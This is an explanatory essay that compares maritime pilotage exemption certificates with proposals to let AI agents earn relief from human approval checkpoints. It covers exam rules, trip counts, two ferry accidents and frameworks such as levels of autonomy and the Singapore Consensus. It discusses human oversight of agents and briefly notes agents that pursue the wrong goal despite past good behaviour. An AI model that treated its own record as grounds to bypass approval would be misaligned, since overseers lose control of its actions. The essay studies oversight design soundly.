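# Can AI agents earn exemption from mandatory human checks, as ship masters earn exemption from pilotage?

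## What is a pilotage exemption, and what would be its counterpart for an AI agent?

A pilotage exemption certificate, or PEC, lets a named ship's officer take particular ships through a particular stretch of water without a pilot. Most European countries with a coast issue them, and the typical holder is a ferry captain who enters the same harbour every day. The officer is exempt from this one safety check because they have already shown the skill a pilot would provide. In 2026 a large group of AI researchers and developers backed a similar idea for AI agents, which are AI systems that can act through software or machines to reach a goal, as well as answer questions. Under this idea, an agent that proved reliable would need less human approval.

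### What a pilot does

A pilot is a mariner with expert knowledge of one port or waterway, much of it about tides, currents and shoals that a stranger cannot easily read off a chart. The pilot goes out by boat, or sometimes by helicopter, boards the ship before it reaches shallow water and guides it in.

Few masters (ship captains) know every harbour on their route this well, and a master's error can damage the port and the coast as well as the ship. Many ports therefore make pilotage compulsory for ships above a certain size. *Study on Pilotage Exemption Certificates* (Artuso, Coleman and colleagues, 2012) surveyed the coastal states of the European Union, plus Croatia and Norway, for the European Commission. The most common threshold was a gross tonnage (a measure of enclosed volume) above 500 or a length above 70 metres, but local rules vary a good deal. In the UK each port sets its own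 threshold, and Southampton's at the time was 61 metres, or 20 metres for a vessel with more than 12 passengers. Ships with dangerous cargo almost always had to take a pilot, whoever was in command.

The pilot does not take over the ship. The master keeps legal command and the pilot advises, though in Norway and Estonia, for instance, the master may let the pilot give steering orders directly. Chen cites the jurist Rodière for the view that this rule is common to all nations, which is slightly too strong. In the Panama Canal the pilot has full responsibility for navigation, and the Greek administration told Artuso and colleagues that the pilot alone has legal authority during the passage. (They count Poland as another exception, but the Polish maritime code, as their own country table reports it, makes the pilot an adviser only.)

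So a port ordinarily requires only the pilot's presence. In Ireland, a master must have a pilot on board but may decline the pilot's advice. In most countries, the pilot may in turn refuse to start or continue if the ship is in no condition to make the passage safely.

### Why ports let some masters go without

The British scheme goes back to a review in 1911. Until then, a haphazard set of local rules had let masters sail without a pilot if they paid a fee, and the reviewers found that these rules had nothing to do with safety. They accepted that some kind of exemption was desirable for masters who made frequent passages, but wanted them to pass an examination first.

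Most PEC holders still have the certificate because they make the same passage often. In Sweden, ferries made about 34,000 of the 46,400 voyages that ships completed on a PEC in 2011. The average French holder used the certificate 179 times that year. At Belfast, ships with a PEC holder turned round in about two hours, against 24 to 36 hours for the rest. Without a PEC holder, a ferry on that timetable would need a pilot each time it entered or left port, perhaps several times a day, and the master would already know what the pilot told them.

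An exemption can also save money. In eleven of the countries that Artuso and colleagues surveyed, a ship with a PEC holder paid no pilotage fee, and most of the others cut the fee by at least half. Germany gave no discount. Norway charges two fees. The first is a readiness fee, which ships above 8,000 gross tons that fall under compulsory pilotage owe whether or not they take a pilot. The government pays to exempt smaller vessels from it, according to the Norwegian Coastal Administration's *Fees 2025*. The second is a fee for the pilot's service, which a PEC holder avoids. That saving can be large, since the agency's annual report, *Årsmelding 2025*, puts the average cost of the service at about 29,800 kroner for each pilot assignment.

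The main reason for exemption is that sending a pilot to a master who has the same expertise is wasteful. Delay is a weaker reason. Most administrations in the 2012 study reported practically no waiting for pilots, and in Norway only 2.7% of assignments in 2025 involved a wait of more than an hour.

There were more than 8,500 PECs in the EU, Croatia and Norway in 2011, most of them in the north. Norway had 2,800, Germany 1,267, Sweden 1,200 and Finland 857, while Cyprus, Greece, Italy and Romania issued none. Norway's number has since grown to 4,318, at the end of 2025. In that year ships made 126,237 voyages in Norwegian waters that fell under the pilotage duty:

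| How the ship met the duty, Norway 2025 | Voyages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An officer on board held a PEC | 84,861 | 67% |
| A pilot came aboard | 39,576 | 31% |
| The authorities granted a dispensation | 1,800 | 1% |

In Norway, in other words, the exemption has become the normal way to comply, and the pilot handles the remainder.

### What the certificate covers

Ports commonly exempt whole classes of vessel from compulsory pilotage, such as small craft, naval ships and fishing boats, whoever is in charge of them. A PEC is instead granted to an individual, who must normally first pass an examination and complete a number of passages in the port.

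It also ties that individual to certain ships and waters, though how tightly varies by country. France and Bulgaria limit each certificate to one vessel. Denmark, Lithuania and Sweden accept sister ships or similar ones. Estonia certifies the officer for a harbour without specifying the ship. In Norway, officers can apply to the Norwegian Coastal Administration to add vessels or areas to an existing certificate. Norwegian certificates come in three classes, plus one for cadets, to reflect different needs and levels of risk in the fairways.

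Some limits depend on conditions at the time. In Belgian harbours, a PEC does not exempt a captain from taking a pilot when visibility drops below 1,000 metres, the wind stays above force 6, or the ship's bow thruster (a sideways propeller that helps it berth) is out of order. The Dutch State Harbour Master can order an exempted captain to take a pilot if safety requires it.

Who grants the certificate also varies by country. In the UK, the harbour authority that runs the port grants it, so Milford Haven Port Authority's *Pilotage Exemption Certificate Requirement* (2025) sets the terms only for Milford Haven. In Norway, a single national agency handles every application.

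Since 2020, shipowners in Norway have been able to apply for permission to meet the pilotage duty by autonomous sailing. Kystverket reports that nobody had applied by the end of 2025.

### Agents and their checkpoints

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al.) defines an AI agent as a compound software system that contains one or more AI models and takes actions in some environment. A small firm might give an agent access to its email, its accounts and its bank. The agent reads an invoice, matches it to an order, fills in the payment, and then waits until the bookkeeper clicks "approve".

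That stop is a human checkpoint, where an agent may not proceed until a person approves. Who can remove a checkpoint depends on where it came from, even though checkpoints all look much the same on a screen.

Some mandatory checks come from law. A statute could forbid the firm to let software pay anyone without human sign-off, and then neither the bookkeeper nor her employer could waive that approval. Existing law tends to be looser. Among other things, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers only high-risk systems, requires that people be able to disregard and override a system's output. This keeps oversight possible but does not require anyone to approve each action.

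Other checks come from an organisation's own policy, such as a rule that a person reviews every payment above €500. In its model framework for agents, Singapore's government urges organisations to define such checkpoints for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and for any others the user specifies. The organisation's management makes these rules and can relax them.

The rest are product settings. Operator, a web-browsing agent that OpenAI released in 2025, asked its user to confirm before it took actions with real-world consequences, and required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email. If a product lets users turn such prompts off, they can do so with a click, without anyone examining the agent first. This is closer to British practice before 1911, when a fee was enough to get an exemption, than to a PEC.

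Compulsory pilotage is a legal checkpoint, and a PEC can exist only because the law also lets somebody lift the duty. In Britain, the Pilotage Act 1987 gives harbour authorities that power, provided they are satisfied that the master or first mate is skilled enough. If a legislature imposed a checkpoint on AI agents and wanted them to be able to earn exemption, it would have to include a similar power. Exempting agents from other kinds of checkpoint requires no new law, which is probably why most experiments will happen there.

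### From approver towards observer

Feng and co-authors classify agents by what the user still has to do. They keep the model, tools and request the same and vary only the user's part, which gives five roles. Their running example is a research report on the use of generative AI.

As an *operator*, the user plans and directs the work, while the agent suggests search terms or completes a line of code. A *collaborator* shares a plan with the agent, perhaps handing over the reading and keeping the data analysis, and can take over the agent's part at any moment. For a *consultant*, the agent runs the project and asks for preferences and direction. The user can pause it and request changes but may have no way to take over the work. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve alone, such as a missing password or a consequential action that needs approval.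 An *observer* can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

The bookkeeper is an approver. An exemption for routine invoices would make her more of an observer for those invoices, but not entirely one, because she would still have to approve payments outside the limits and the firm could cancel the exemption. Similarly, the master of an exempted ship sails without a pilot, but the Dutch harbour master, for example, can still put one on board.

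*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* is useful here for another reason. Its central argument is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability: a very capable agent still has low autonomy if its developer makes it consult the user before every action. By the same logic an agent does not become exempt by becoming good. Somebody has to decide that it is good enough, just as a captain who knows a harbour perfectly must go on taking pilots until the authority issues the certificate. (The same essay proposes third-party "autonomy certificates" that would cap the level at which an agent may run.)

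Feng and co-authors think the risks of making the human a pure observer, the far end of their scale, may outweigh the benefits in most cases. When nobody intervenes, small errors can compound over many steps. They allow exceptions, such as agents in a closed environment whose actions cannot affect the outside world, and work so complex that human intervention would make the result worse.

### The proposal and its backers

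The idea that an agent should earn exemption from checkpoints has broad support in principle. The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities came out of a meeting in Singapore that May and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including academics, people from government safety institutes, and staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Alibaba. A companion report on agents sets out ten principles for managing their risks, and Principle 10 concerns human oversight.

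It starts from the premise that people cannot approve each step once agents carry out long chains of actions. It therefore proposes relaxing approval requirements as an agent demonstrates reliability, so that "expanded agent autonomy is earned rather than granted by default". It advises developers to use data on the agent's performance to decide when to relax a requirement, and to base the amount of human intervention on how risky and how reversible an action is.

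These are two different ideas, and ports use both. In a reply to a US government consultation, Microsoft recommended sending only the higher-impact or uncertain actions to a person. This is like excusing small ships from pilotage, because it sorts cases by what is at stake. Relaxing the requirement because a particular agent has done well so far is the counterpart of a PEC. It requires evidence about that agent and somebody to judge the evidence.

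Principle 10 gives little detail on that point. It sets no pass mark, appoints no examiner and has no procedure for withdrawing the freedom. The drafters concede that governance lags behind the way developers already grant and adjust autonomy. Their companion report also leaves out agents that work exactly as their engineers built them but still pursue the wrong goal, which is a problem for a scheme that relies on past good behaviour. Ports have had more than a century to work out their procedures, which is the main reason to study their experience.

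The two arrangements match reasonably well, except in who has the final say. A pilot advises a master who keeps command, whereas the bookkeeper can refuse a payment and the agent has no right to overrule her. A firm that exempts an agent therefore gives up a veto, which looks like a bigger concession than a port makes when it exempts a master and gives up a second expert on the bridge. In most countries a PEC holder can also incur civil or criminal liability for a mistake, but an agent cannot, so some person or company has to answer for whatever it does without review.

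| In the port | For an AI agent | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| The waters the PEC covers | The scope of the exemption: its tasks, environment and limits | Paying known suppliers, up to a fixed sum |
| The ship | The tools the agent works with | Accounting software and access to the bank |
| The master | The agent | The invoice agent |
| The pilot | The human reviewer | The bookkeeper |
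| The harbour authority | Whoever grants the exemption | The firm's management, or a regulator if the checkpoint comes from law |

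## How do port authorities decide who qualifies?

Most ports that issue PECs ask for the same things in roughly the same order. The applicant shows a master's or chief officer's licence, and often a medical certificate. They then make qualifying trips, which are supervised passages in and out of the port, usually with a pilot on board. After that they sit an examination about the port, and a pilot watches them take the ship through the port. If they pass, the authority issues a certificate that names the officer, the area and usually the ships.

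In the invoice example, a qualifying trip corresponds to a payment that the agent prepares and the bookkeeper checks before any money moves. She would have made that check anyway, just as the ship would have carried a pilot, so collecting the evidence takes little extra work.

The licence covers only general competence. When Artuso and colleagues surveyed European practice in 2012, the countries that issued PECs generally required a licence, and Bulgaria, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta and Portugal accepted only a master's licence. Several countries saw no need for a separate medical certificate, because officers must already be medically fit to hold the licence. The remaining requirements concern the particular port and vary a great deal.

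### The test in British law

In the UK, section 8 of the Pilotage Act 1987 governs pilotage exemption certificates. The harbour authority must grant a certificate to a deck officer who applies if it is satisfied that the officer's "skill, experience and local knowledge" make them capable of piloting their ship in the harbour, or in a stated part of it. If the authority thinks safety requires it, the officer must also know enough English to pilot the ship safely. The Act originally allowed only masters and first mates to qualify. A certificate can also cover other ships that it names.

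Section 8 does not define skill, experience or local knowledge, or specify a number of trips. An authority can assess applicants by examination or by other reasonable requirements. Each port therefore decides how applicants prove they have the abilities the Act requires.

Under the Act, an authority "shall" grant the certificate once it is satisfied that the applicant meets the test, so it cannot then refuse. Belfast Harbour's *Revised Pilotage Directions PECs SEPT 2019* (2019) sets out the same test but uses "may grant" instead. A port's directions cannot remove a duty that Parliament imposed, so a qualified officer has the same claim to a certificate in Belfast as anywhere else.

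The Act also limits how hard an authority can make the process. The authority's requirements must not be "unduly onerous" given the difficulty and danger of navigating that harbour, so the authority for an easy harbour cannot simply copy the requirements of a hard one. The requirements also cannot be stricter than those for people applying to become pilots there. Fees may cover only administrative costs. Before refusing an application, an authority must give its reasons in writing and let the applicant respond.

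A conflict of interest probably explains these limits. British harbour authorities are responsible for both the pilotage service and exemptions from it, and each new PEC holder is a customer who needs fewer pilots. Without these limits, an authority could protect its income by setting an examination that few people could pass.

A port authority whose harbour has unusual hazards can ask the Secretary of State for permission to refuse certificates even to officers who meet the test. The permission lasts at most three years, and any certificates the authority has already granted lapse.

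Section 8 limits how much an authority can demand of applicants but sets no minimum. The section's only safeguard against demanding too little is that the authority must be "satisfied", and the authority largely decides for itself what satisfies it.

A law on this model would go further than the Singapore proposal for AI agents, which lets developers decide when to relax human checks. A firm whose agent met the test would be entitled to the exemption, and a regulator that refused it would have to explain in writing which requirements the agent had not met.

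### One rulebook, step by step

Safe Transport Victoria, the regulator in the Australian state of Victoria, has set out its method in much more detail in *Training and Certification of Pilot Exempt Masters for Victorian Ports* (Marine Standard 6.3). The standard took effect in June 2012, and the regulator was still applying it in 2026. Only masters can apply, and their vessel must be over 35 metres long and visit a Victorian port regularly.

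The applicant first needs a master's certificate from the Australian Maritime Safety Authority, or a foreign equivalent that Australia accepts, and enough English to do the job safely. They also need a general health check and an eyesight check, both from the previous six months. They then spend at least five hours observing from the bridge of a tug working in the port, and visit the port office to learn its procedures.

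Next come the qualifying trips, all within the twelve months before the application. On these the master commands the ship with a pilot on board. The number depends on the port and the length of the ship:

| Port | Ships over 80 metres | Ships up to 80 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Melbourne or Geelong | 6 in, 6 out | 3 in, 3 out |
| Hastings | 6 in, 6 out | 3 in, 3 out |
| Portland | 3 in, 3 out | 2 in, 2 out |

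At least one trip in each direction has to be in darkness.

An officer who is not in command can also count trips towards qualifying, as chief officer or as a spare master, even if they only watch from the bridge. They must make one extra trip each way, which seems generous, since seven passages spent watching then count about as much as six in command. A master who already holds an exemption can take the pilot's place on some of these trips, but a pilot must have charge on at least one trip each way in every channel.

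Within three months of finishing the trips, the applicant applies for an oral examination. It covers the port's lights, buoys, shoals, tides and currents, as well as passage planning, radio procedure, the use of tugs, environmental management and the port's rules. The applicant has to show a thorough understanding of every area. Those who fail are told what knowledge or practice they still need and can try again. The examiner also considers the ship, and may recommend more experience for the applicant or limits on the certificate.

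The last step is two check trips, one in and one out, which can begin only when everything else is complete. The applicant must by then be the ship's master, so someone who has qualified by watching has to show that they can do the work. The assessor is a check pilot, who needs the regulator's authorisation and at least five years with an unrestricted licence for the port. The master of a 120-metre ship therefore makes fourteen passages in or out of Melbourne with a pilot watching before making one alone.

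The certificate lasts two years. It names the port and the ship or ships, and the regulator can narrow it to a single berth.

Much of the evidence comes from people other than the applicant. Safe Transport Victoria's *Application for a pilotage exemption certificate* requires the master to submit trip dockets from the company that supplied the pilots, and letters from a tug master and the harbour master's office. Making a false statement is an offence. The weakest evidence is probably the testimonial to the master's experience, ability and conduct, because the ship's owner or manager writes it and may want the certificate as much as the master does.

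Tankers longer than 185 metres cannot qualify. For other ships above that length, the regulator uses its own judgement as well as the trip counts. It considers how often the ship calls, how long it stays away, the master's previous experience and the harbour master's opinion. The examiner can recommend further training or examinations, and the owner can offer extra training with pilots or on a simulator. The regulator can also ask for more trips with licensed pilots rather than exempt masters.

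The standard gives no figures for any of these extras. That is reasonable if few such ships apply and each is different, but it means the master of a very large ship cannot know in advance how much evidence will be enough.

### How widely trip counts vary

Victoria's numbers are low compared with some in Europe. The requirements that Artuso and colleagues collected in 2012 varied widely. In the table, a call is one visit to the port, normally one passage in and one out.

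| Place (2012) | Trips required before a PEC |
|---|---|
| Bremerhaven, ships over 120 metres | 48 calls in a year |
| Antwerp, right bank | 25 in and 25 out in a year |
| Antwerp, left bank | 20 in and 20 out in a year |
| Denmark, most difficult areas | 20 calls in a year |
| Tees | 12 in and 12 out in a year |
| Belfast | 6 in and 6 out in a year |
| Norway | 6 calls in three months, or a year as a duty navigator in Norwegian waters, including the PEC area |
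| Gdynia and Gdańsk, except tankers | 3 in and 3 out |
| Sweden | 2 information passages |

Some of this variation follows the difficulty of the water. Denmark sorted its pilotage areas into four categories. A areas, often among the most difficult and dangerous, required 20 calls a year, B areas required 10, and C areas required no more than 5. A* areas required 20 at first, then 10 once an officer had held the certificate for five years in a row. Other countries based the requirement on the type of ship. Finland required 10 voyages from officers of cargo ships and 30 from officers of passenger ships, which suggests that it wanted more proof where more lives were at stake.

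Difficulty and stakes do not explain everything, though. Sweden's harbours are not uniquely easy, and its low number reflects a different idea of how an officer shows competence.

### What a trip count assumes

Requiring a minimum number of trips is based on the idea that people learn a harbour by repetition, so an officer who has made enough passages will be competent. The number of trips is easy to check and hard to dispute. Bremerhaven required the most trips of any port in the survey, but apparently did not use the theory examination that officers of larger ships had to take elsewhere in Germany.

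The weakness of counting trips is that some teach more than others. Fifty passages on calm summer days may teach an officer less about a harbour than ten in winter, so several ports also set conditions on the trips. Malta, which issues PECs only to masters of fast passenger craft, required half of the twelve manoeuvres to be at night. Belfast required a quarter of the trips to be in darkness and eight of the twelve to be within the last six months, and would not accept trips all made in one month. Riga, by contrast, required twelve calls within three months, presumably so that the knowledge was fresh.

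### What an examination assumes

In Sweden, a candidate could apply after two passages on which a pilot explained the fairway. The candidate then had to complete a "blind chart" by filling in from memory all the details of the fairway and port on a blank map. Finally, they took a practical examination, with one passage in each direction.

Here the authority tests the knowledge directly, however the candidate acquired it. Quick learners need not make extra trips to meet a quota, and a long fairway automatically takes more preparation than a short one. In practice, according to Artuso and colleagues, candidates needed far more than two passages to have a chance of passing. They also report that pass rates in PEC examinations are generally high. This is poor evidence that the examinations are easy, because Artuso and colleagues attribute the high rates to applicants who sail the route often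 and can judge when they are ready.

The blank chart test works partly because few officers could draw a whole fairway from memory without having sailed it many times, so the drawing is also indirect evidence of practice. Recall is much weaker evidence of practice in an AI agent. A model might reproduce a chart from its training data, or a company's payment rules from a document it has just read, and this would show very little about how well it acts on them.

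Examinations can also test language as well as navigation. Estonia held its examination only in Estonian at the time, although many of its PEC holders were Finns and some were Swedes. An officer needs to talk to the port and other ships, but Portugal would accept a master who didn't speak Portuguese if the second officer did or an interpreter was on board.

### What an assessed passage assumes

Most countries in the survey added a practical test to the written or oral one. The practical test gives the most direct evidence available, because an expert watches the candidate do the actual job, but the sample is very small. If a master makes two check trips, both in good weather, the examiner has to infer from the trip record and the oral examination how the master would handle the port in other conditions. Tees got somewhat more evidence from its trips by having a senior pilot observe four of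 the twenty-four, towards the end, when the candidate should have been close to ready.

Rotterdam has since rebuilt its scheme around instruction and testing. In 2012 the port wanted at least 18 trips a year under a pilot, as well as examinations. Under the Port of Rotterdam's *Information Guide Pilotage Exemption Certificates* (2024), a candidate normally takes five modules for one route:

1. Shipping law.
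2. The necessary Dutch and English.
3. Three instruction trips in and three out, on which a pilot teaches them about the route.
4. Knowledge of the region, including its communication and tug procedures.
5. Two assessed trips in and one out.

The candidate now makes nine trips, half the old number, but spends six of them learning from a pilot and three being judged by one. The port can waive some modules if the candidate already has the knowledge. The certificate names one officer and covers at most eight combinations of ship and route.

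Rotterdam sets much easier terms for certain small ships. If a ship is under 115 metres long, no more than 18 metres high from the keel and works within 200 nautical miles of the coast, its master needs only the law and language modules to sail without a pilot. The master does not have to make supervised trips or take a test of regional knowledge.

The Netherlands still counts calls. The national rules in the Staatscourant (2020), the Dutch government gazette, require an officer to make 3, 6, 12 or 18 calls a year to keep a certificate, depending on its type. These minimums do not apply to earning a certificate.

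### Who does the judging

A pilot usually decides whether a candidate performed well enough. Under the Flemish rules for the coast and the Scheldt, published by the region's maritime agency, a commander who passes a proficiency test receives the general certificate (MDK, 2025). A chief pilot chairs the three-person examination committee, and an official with nautical experience supervises. The official and the three committee members each give a separate assessment. The majority decides, and the chair breaks a tie.

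In Rotterdam, the pilots' organisation runs the training and examinations, while the harbour master admits candidates and issues the certificates. In Denmark in 2012, a pilot conducted the oral test alongside an official from the maritime authority or someone it had appointed.

Pilots are the obvious examiners because they know the water best, but they lose some work with each candidate they pass, so pairing them with an official is a sensible precaution. Milford Haven went a little further and used a committee of the harbour master, a pilot and an independent mariner.

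Shipping companies have the opposite incentive, and so would a firm that wants its AI agents to work without review. *PEC (Pilotage Exemption Certificates)*, from the confidential safety-reporting programme CHIRP, includes a complaint that illustrates this incentive from inside a company. The writer worked for a European ferry service with several sailings a day, all under PEC holders.

The writer alleged that the company was rushing as many masters and mates as possible through their PECs to save "a few pennies". They were sure the port authority was under pressure to pass people after the minimum number of trips instead of examining their ability, and had heard rumours that it made allowances for poor English. The port required six voyages in and six out, while Zeebrugge, which the writer thought an easier port, required 24 each way. In recent months, the company's PEC holders had touched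 bottom, come too close to other ships and nearly hit berths. The writer blamed inexperience, excessive speed and failure to allow for the tide, among other things.

CHIRP passed the complaint to the port, which called the allegation that it issued PECs after minimal trips and no examination "wholly unfounded". The port said its process included an oral examination, a practical assessment by a first-class pilot, an interview with a harbour master, a briefing on port operations, and checks of candidates' certificates and English. A licensing committee of executive and non-executive board members authorised each PEC. The port also said its process went beyond the government's guide to good practice.

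The complaint is weak evidence because it comes from one anonymous employee, relies partly on rumour, and does not show that the officers in the incidents were newly qualified. Six trips each way was also a fairly ordinary requirement, the same as Belfast's in 2012 and Melbourne's for larger ships. However, the 2012 survey supports the comparison with Zeebrugge, as it gives the same figure of 24 trips each way for Flemish waters outside Antwerp's docks.

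The port's reply, at least in the extract that CHIRP published, does not settle whether the port was really testing ability, as the writer had said it was not. The writer had not denied that there was an examination, and a list of procedures cannot show whether it tests ability. The share of candidates who failed would have helped, as would a comparison of incidents among new and experienced PEC holders, but neither side gave these figures. The published reply also does not mention the incidents.

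CHIRP's advisory board acknowledged that the parties had different interests and concentrated on the requirements of the 1987 Act, without ruling on who was right. It also noted that the Maritime and Coastguard Agency was about to start monitoring whether ports kept to the standards in their own safety management systems. Such monitoring could catch a port that skipped its own examination but could miss one that followed requirements it had set too low.

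## How do ports weigh local knowledge against general competence, and does the balance carry over to AI?

Before a port grants a PEC, it must be satisfied that the officer is a competent mariner, which the licence is meant to show, can handle the particular ship, and knows the particular waters. An officer can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, a master with thirty years at sea may never have sailed in the Humber, and someone who knows every sandbank there may never have turned a 170-metre ship in a dock.

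### Who knows more, the pilot or the ship's own officers?

Artuso and colleagues asked European administrations and ports how PECs affect safety, and the answers depended a good deal on which of these abilities the respondent had in mind.

Belfast thought that PEC holders would never have "the totality of port or ship handling experience" of a harbour pilot. A pilot handles many kinds of ship, whereas a PEC holder typically brings in the same one every time. Belfast considered its PEC holders competent in normal circumstances, but it worried about abnormal ones. PEC holders there mostly work on ferries and container ships, which usually manoeuvre without tugs, so they may have little practice with a tug when they need one. Belfast wanted ports to add towage endorsements to PECs.

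Sweden instead stressed knowledge of the ship. It said a PEC might reduce safety somewhat, within acceptable limits, but "the officers are the experts on their particular ship". One master in the survey said that no pilot would ever know a ship's peculiarities as its own master does. A port respondent agreed that this knowledge helps when the ship is docking.

Belfast and Sweden can both be right. The pilot knows more about the port and about ships in general, while the officer knows more about their own ship. Which one is safer depends on what goes wrong. If the tide is unusual, the pilot is probably the better person to have in charge, but if the ship is slow to answer its rudder, the officer may notice first.

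Croatia answered that there could be no generic exemptions, because pilotage depends so heavily on local knowledge and experience. Belgium similarly said that, for example, a coastal port behind a breakwater is not comparable with a river port that ships enter through locks.

The Irish port of Drogheda said the standard of many senior officers with internationally recognised certificates gave cause for concern. If that is true, a port also takes a risk when it treats the right certificate as proof of general competence.

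### Extending a certificate to a sister ship

Assessing knowledge of the ship separately from knowledge of the waters can spare officers who change ships from being re-examined on a harbour they already know. ANAVE, the Spanish shipowners' association, argued that these officers should only have to meet any extra requirements for the new type of ship.

Swedish practice comes close to this. An officer can ask to add another ship to the certificate, and the authority compares its dimensions with those of the ship already approved. If they are similar, the authority can simply add the ship, but if they differ significantly, the officer may have to take another practical examination. In France, the state's local representative can extend a certificate to ships with comparable safety equipment, manoeuvring and navigation.

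These rules assume that ships of similar size and build are similar to pilot, which is reasonable as far as the hull and engines go. But an officer also depends on the equipment and other people on the bridge, which can differ a great deal between two ships from the same yard.

Two British accidents show how much this can matter. In each, a ferry company had chartered a ship from another operator and put one of its own PEC holders aboard.

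### Ursine at Hull, 2007

Ursine was a roll-on, roll-off ferry, which lorries can drive on and off. P&O chartered it to carry freight between Rotterdam and Hull, and it first arrived in Hull on 13 November 2007. The UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) investigated the events that followed.

According to MAIB's *investigation of the contact between Ursine and Pride of Bruges* (2008), Ursine's master had five years' experience in command, all of it on large bulk carriers, where he always had a pilot to advise him and usually had tugs to help him berth. He had commanded Ursine, his first roll-on, roll-off ship, for about three weeks, and he had never been to Hull.

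The PEC holder knew the Humber well. He had made 18 trips to qualify, and had then spent more than a year piloting another chartered ship on the same route. But on that ship he took charge only in the river, and the master, an experienced ship handler, took over at the lock into the docks.

The harbour authority had never tested what he could do beyond that point. A senior pilot had assessed him on the river passage but not on ship handling, because chief officers did not normally handle ships in the docks. The examination had no detailed questions about manoeuvring there either, because port officials wrongly believed that the enclosed docks were outside the authority's area. When P&O telephoned to ask the authority to add Ursine to his certificate, the pilot operations manager agreed, knowing that it was similar in size and handling to a ship already listed. Because the authority trusted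 P&O to train its officers, it had previously added two much larger passenger ferries on which he had never been master or mate.

As Ursine approached the lock, the PEC holder assumed that the master would handle the ship, and the master assumed that the PEC holder would. Both ended up working the controls. They then spent about 25 minutes in the lock while it filled, but did not settle who was in charge. The PEC holder could see that the master was uneasy and spent most of that time reassuring him.

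They left the lock stern first and headed for a berth called 5 Quay Middle, where another ferry, Pride of Bruges, was already moored. Neither man could see the berth from the controls. An officer at the stern radioed the distance to the other ship. The newly promoted chief officer had not been told clearly where Ursine was meant to berth, so he repeated the figures in a level voice. When the distance fell to eight metres, the officer at the stern ran. Ursine hit Pride of Bruges, pushed it back about two metres and broke three of its mooring lines. Nobody was hurt.

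The PEC holder knew the river, but neither he nor the master had the skill to handle this ship in a dock. The PEC holder's local knowledge also misled him. MAIB's safety flyer, *Ursine contact with Pride of Bruges* (2008), records that he assumed 5 Quay Middle would be free because Pride of Bruges normally used the next berth along. Someone new to Hull would probably have asked. The port confirmed berths for other ships when they were at the lock, but not for those going to the P&O terminal.

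The harbour authority later revised its examination to include ship handling. P&O decided to use pilots where necessary while a new master or PEC holder got used to a port or a ship.

### Arrow at Aberdeen, 2020

Arrow is a harder case, because the PEC holder seems to have had all three abilities. He normally worked as chief officer of Helliar, a freight ferry that Serco Northlink ran between Aberdeen and the northern isles. While Helliar was in dock for maintenance, the company chartered Arrow, a nearly identical sister ship, and sent him with it. His Aberdeen certificate covered both ships and a third sister, Hildasay.

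MAIB's *investigation of the grounding of the ro-ro freight ferry Arrow* (2021) found that the ship's master had made the required number of assessed passages with Aberdeen pilots and passed an examination that covered navigation in fog. In the first half of 2020 he had entered or left the port 27 times, 15 of them aboard Arrow.

On the morning of 25 June, there were fog patches along the coast. The PEC holder checked webcams on his phone, saw that the basin inside the harbour was clear, and carried on. The fog closed in when the ship was about 0.3 nautical miles from the entrance, while it could still have turned back. The master checked that the PEC holder still meant to go in, and the PEC holder said yes.

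The channel at Aberdeen is 70 metres wide at its narrowest. Arrow was about 20 metres wide, so if it stayed straight and central it had 25 metres to spare on each side. But a ship at an angle to the channel takes up more of its width, so Arrow needed 41 metres at 10 degrees off course and 65 metres at 22 degrees.

The PEC holder was steering and navigating at the same time. His main guide was a line on the radar screen, drawn at a fixed distance from a breakwater. As long as the echo of the breakwater moved along the line, the ship was on course. The electronic chart was 2.5 metres away, too far to be much use to him.

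Arrow drifted to the northern edge of the channel before anyone noticed. The PEC holder applied about 10 degrees of rudder, which MAIB thinks would probably have been enough. The master urged him to apply more, and he increased it to 30 degrees. The ship swung to 22 degrees off course and crossed the channel. At about that moment, the breakwater moved off the radar screen. He tried to turn back fifteen seconds later, and Arrow ran onto the southern bank at 6.5 knots. There were no injuries or pollution, but the ship was out of service for four weeks.

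MAIB later put experienced mariners on a simulator to repeat the entry. They found it straightforward in fog as long as the ship stayed close to its course and needed only small corrections. Once the ship had turned 22 degrees, they ran aground every time. They had much better control when one person steered and another navigated.

Local knowledge could not make up for the PEC holder's lack of help on the bridge. Serco Northlink's procedures required a team briefing before every arrival and required masters to share out the work, so he had probably become used to more support than he got on Arrow, where a different company's procedures applied. There was no full briefing, and nobody else took the wheel. As a fairly junior officer on someone else's ship, he did not feel able to object. None of this had caused trouble in clear weather, so the problem had not shown up in his 27 passages. The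 crew had also left Aberdeen safely in thinner fog a few days earlier, which may have persuaded them that their arrangements were good enough.

| Officer | General competence | The ship | The waters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ursine's master | Master's licence, five years in command | About three weeks in command, no earlier service on this type | First visit |
| Ursine's PEC holder | Master's licence | First voyage on it, little ship handling on any ship | More than a year of piloting on the Humber, but not in the docks |
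| Arrow's PEC holder | Chief mate's licence | 15 entries and exits that year | 27 entries and exits that year |

The table would have been enough to predict trouble for Ursine, but not for Arrow. The Humber authority approved Ursine's PEC holder without testing an ability he turned out to need. Aberdeen had tested Arrow's PEC holder on everything in the table, but had not found out how he would cope in thick fog with this crew. Aberdeen has since introduced practical checks for PEC holders who move to a ship with a different safety management system. It also developed a programme with Serco Northlink to train ferry PEC holders to the same level in fog as its own pilots.

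### Where an agent keeps its local knowledge

The invoice agent needs all three abilities too. It has to read accurately, add up and follow instructions. It has to use the firm's accounting package and its bank's payment screen. And it has to know the firm: which suppliers bill in instalments, who may approve a rush order, and which supplier tends to send the same invoice twice.

A ship's officer keeps all of this in memory, but an agent's knowledge of a workplace can be stored in four places, each of which can fail in its own way.

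During training, the model learns its general skills and a fair amount about widely used software. It is unlikely to learn much about one small firm unless the firm trains it further on its own records. Whatever it learns is only as recent as the training data.

The written instructions that the firm gives the agent at the start of each job contain only what somebody thought to write down. The bookkeeper may never have mentioned the duplicate invoices, because she has caught them for years without thinking about it.

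**Stored memory.** Some systems save notes from one job and load them for the next. These notes are the closest thing to a PEC holder's experience, and they have the weakness that showed up at Hull. A note of a supplier's bank account is useful until the supplier changes banks. After that it is worse than no note, because it gives the agent a reason not to check.

The agent can search the firm's files while it works. This could correct the outdated note, but only if the agent looks and the file is up to date.

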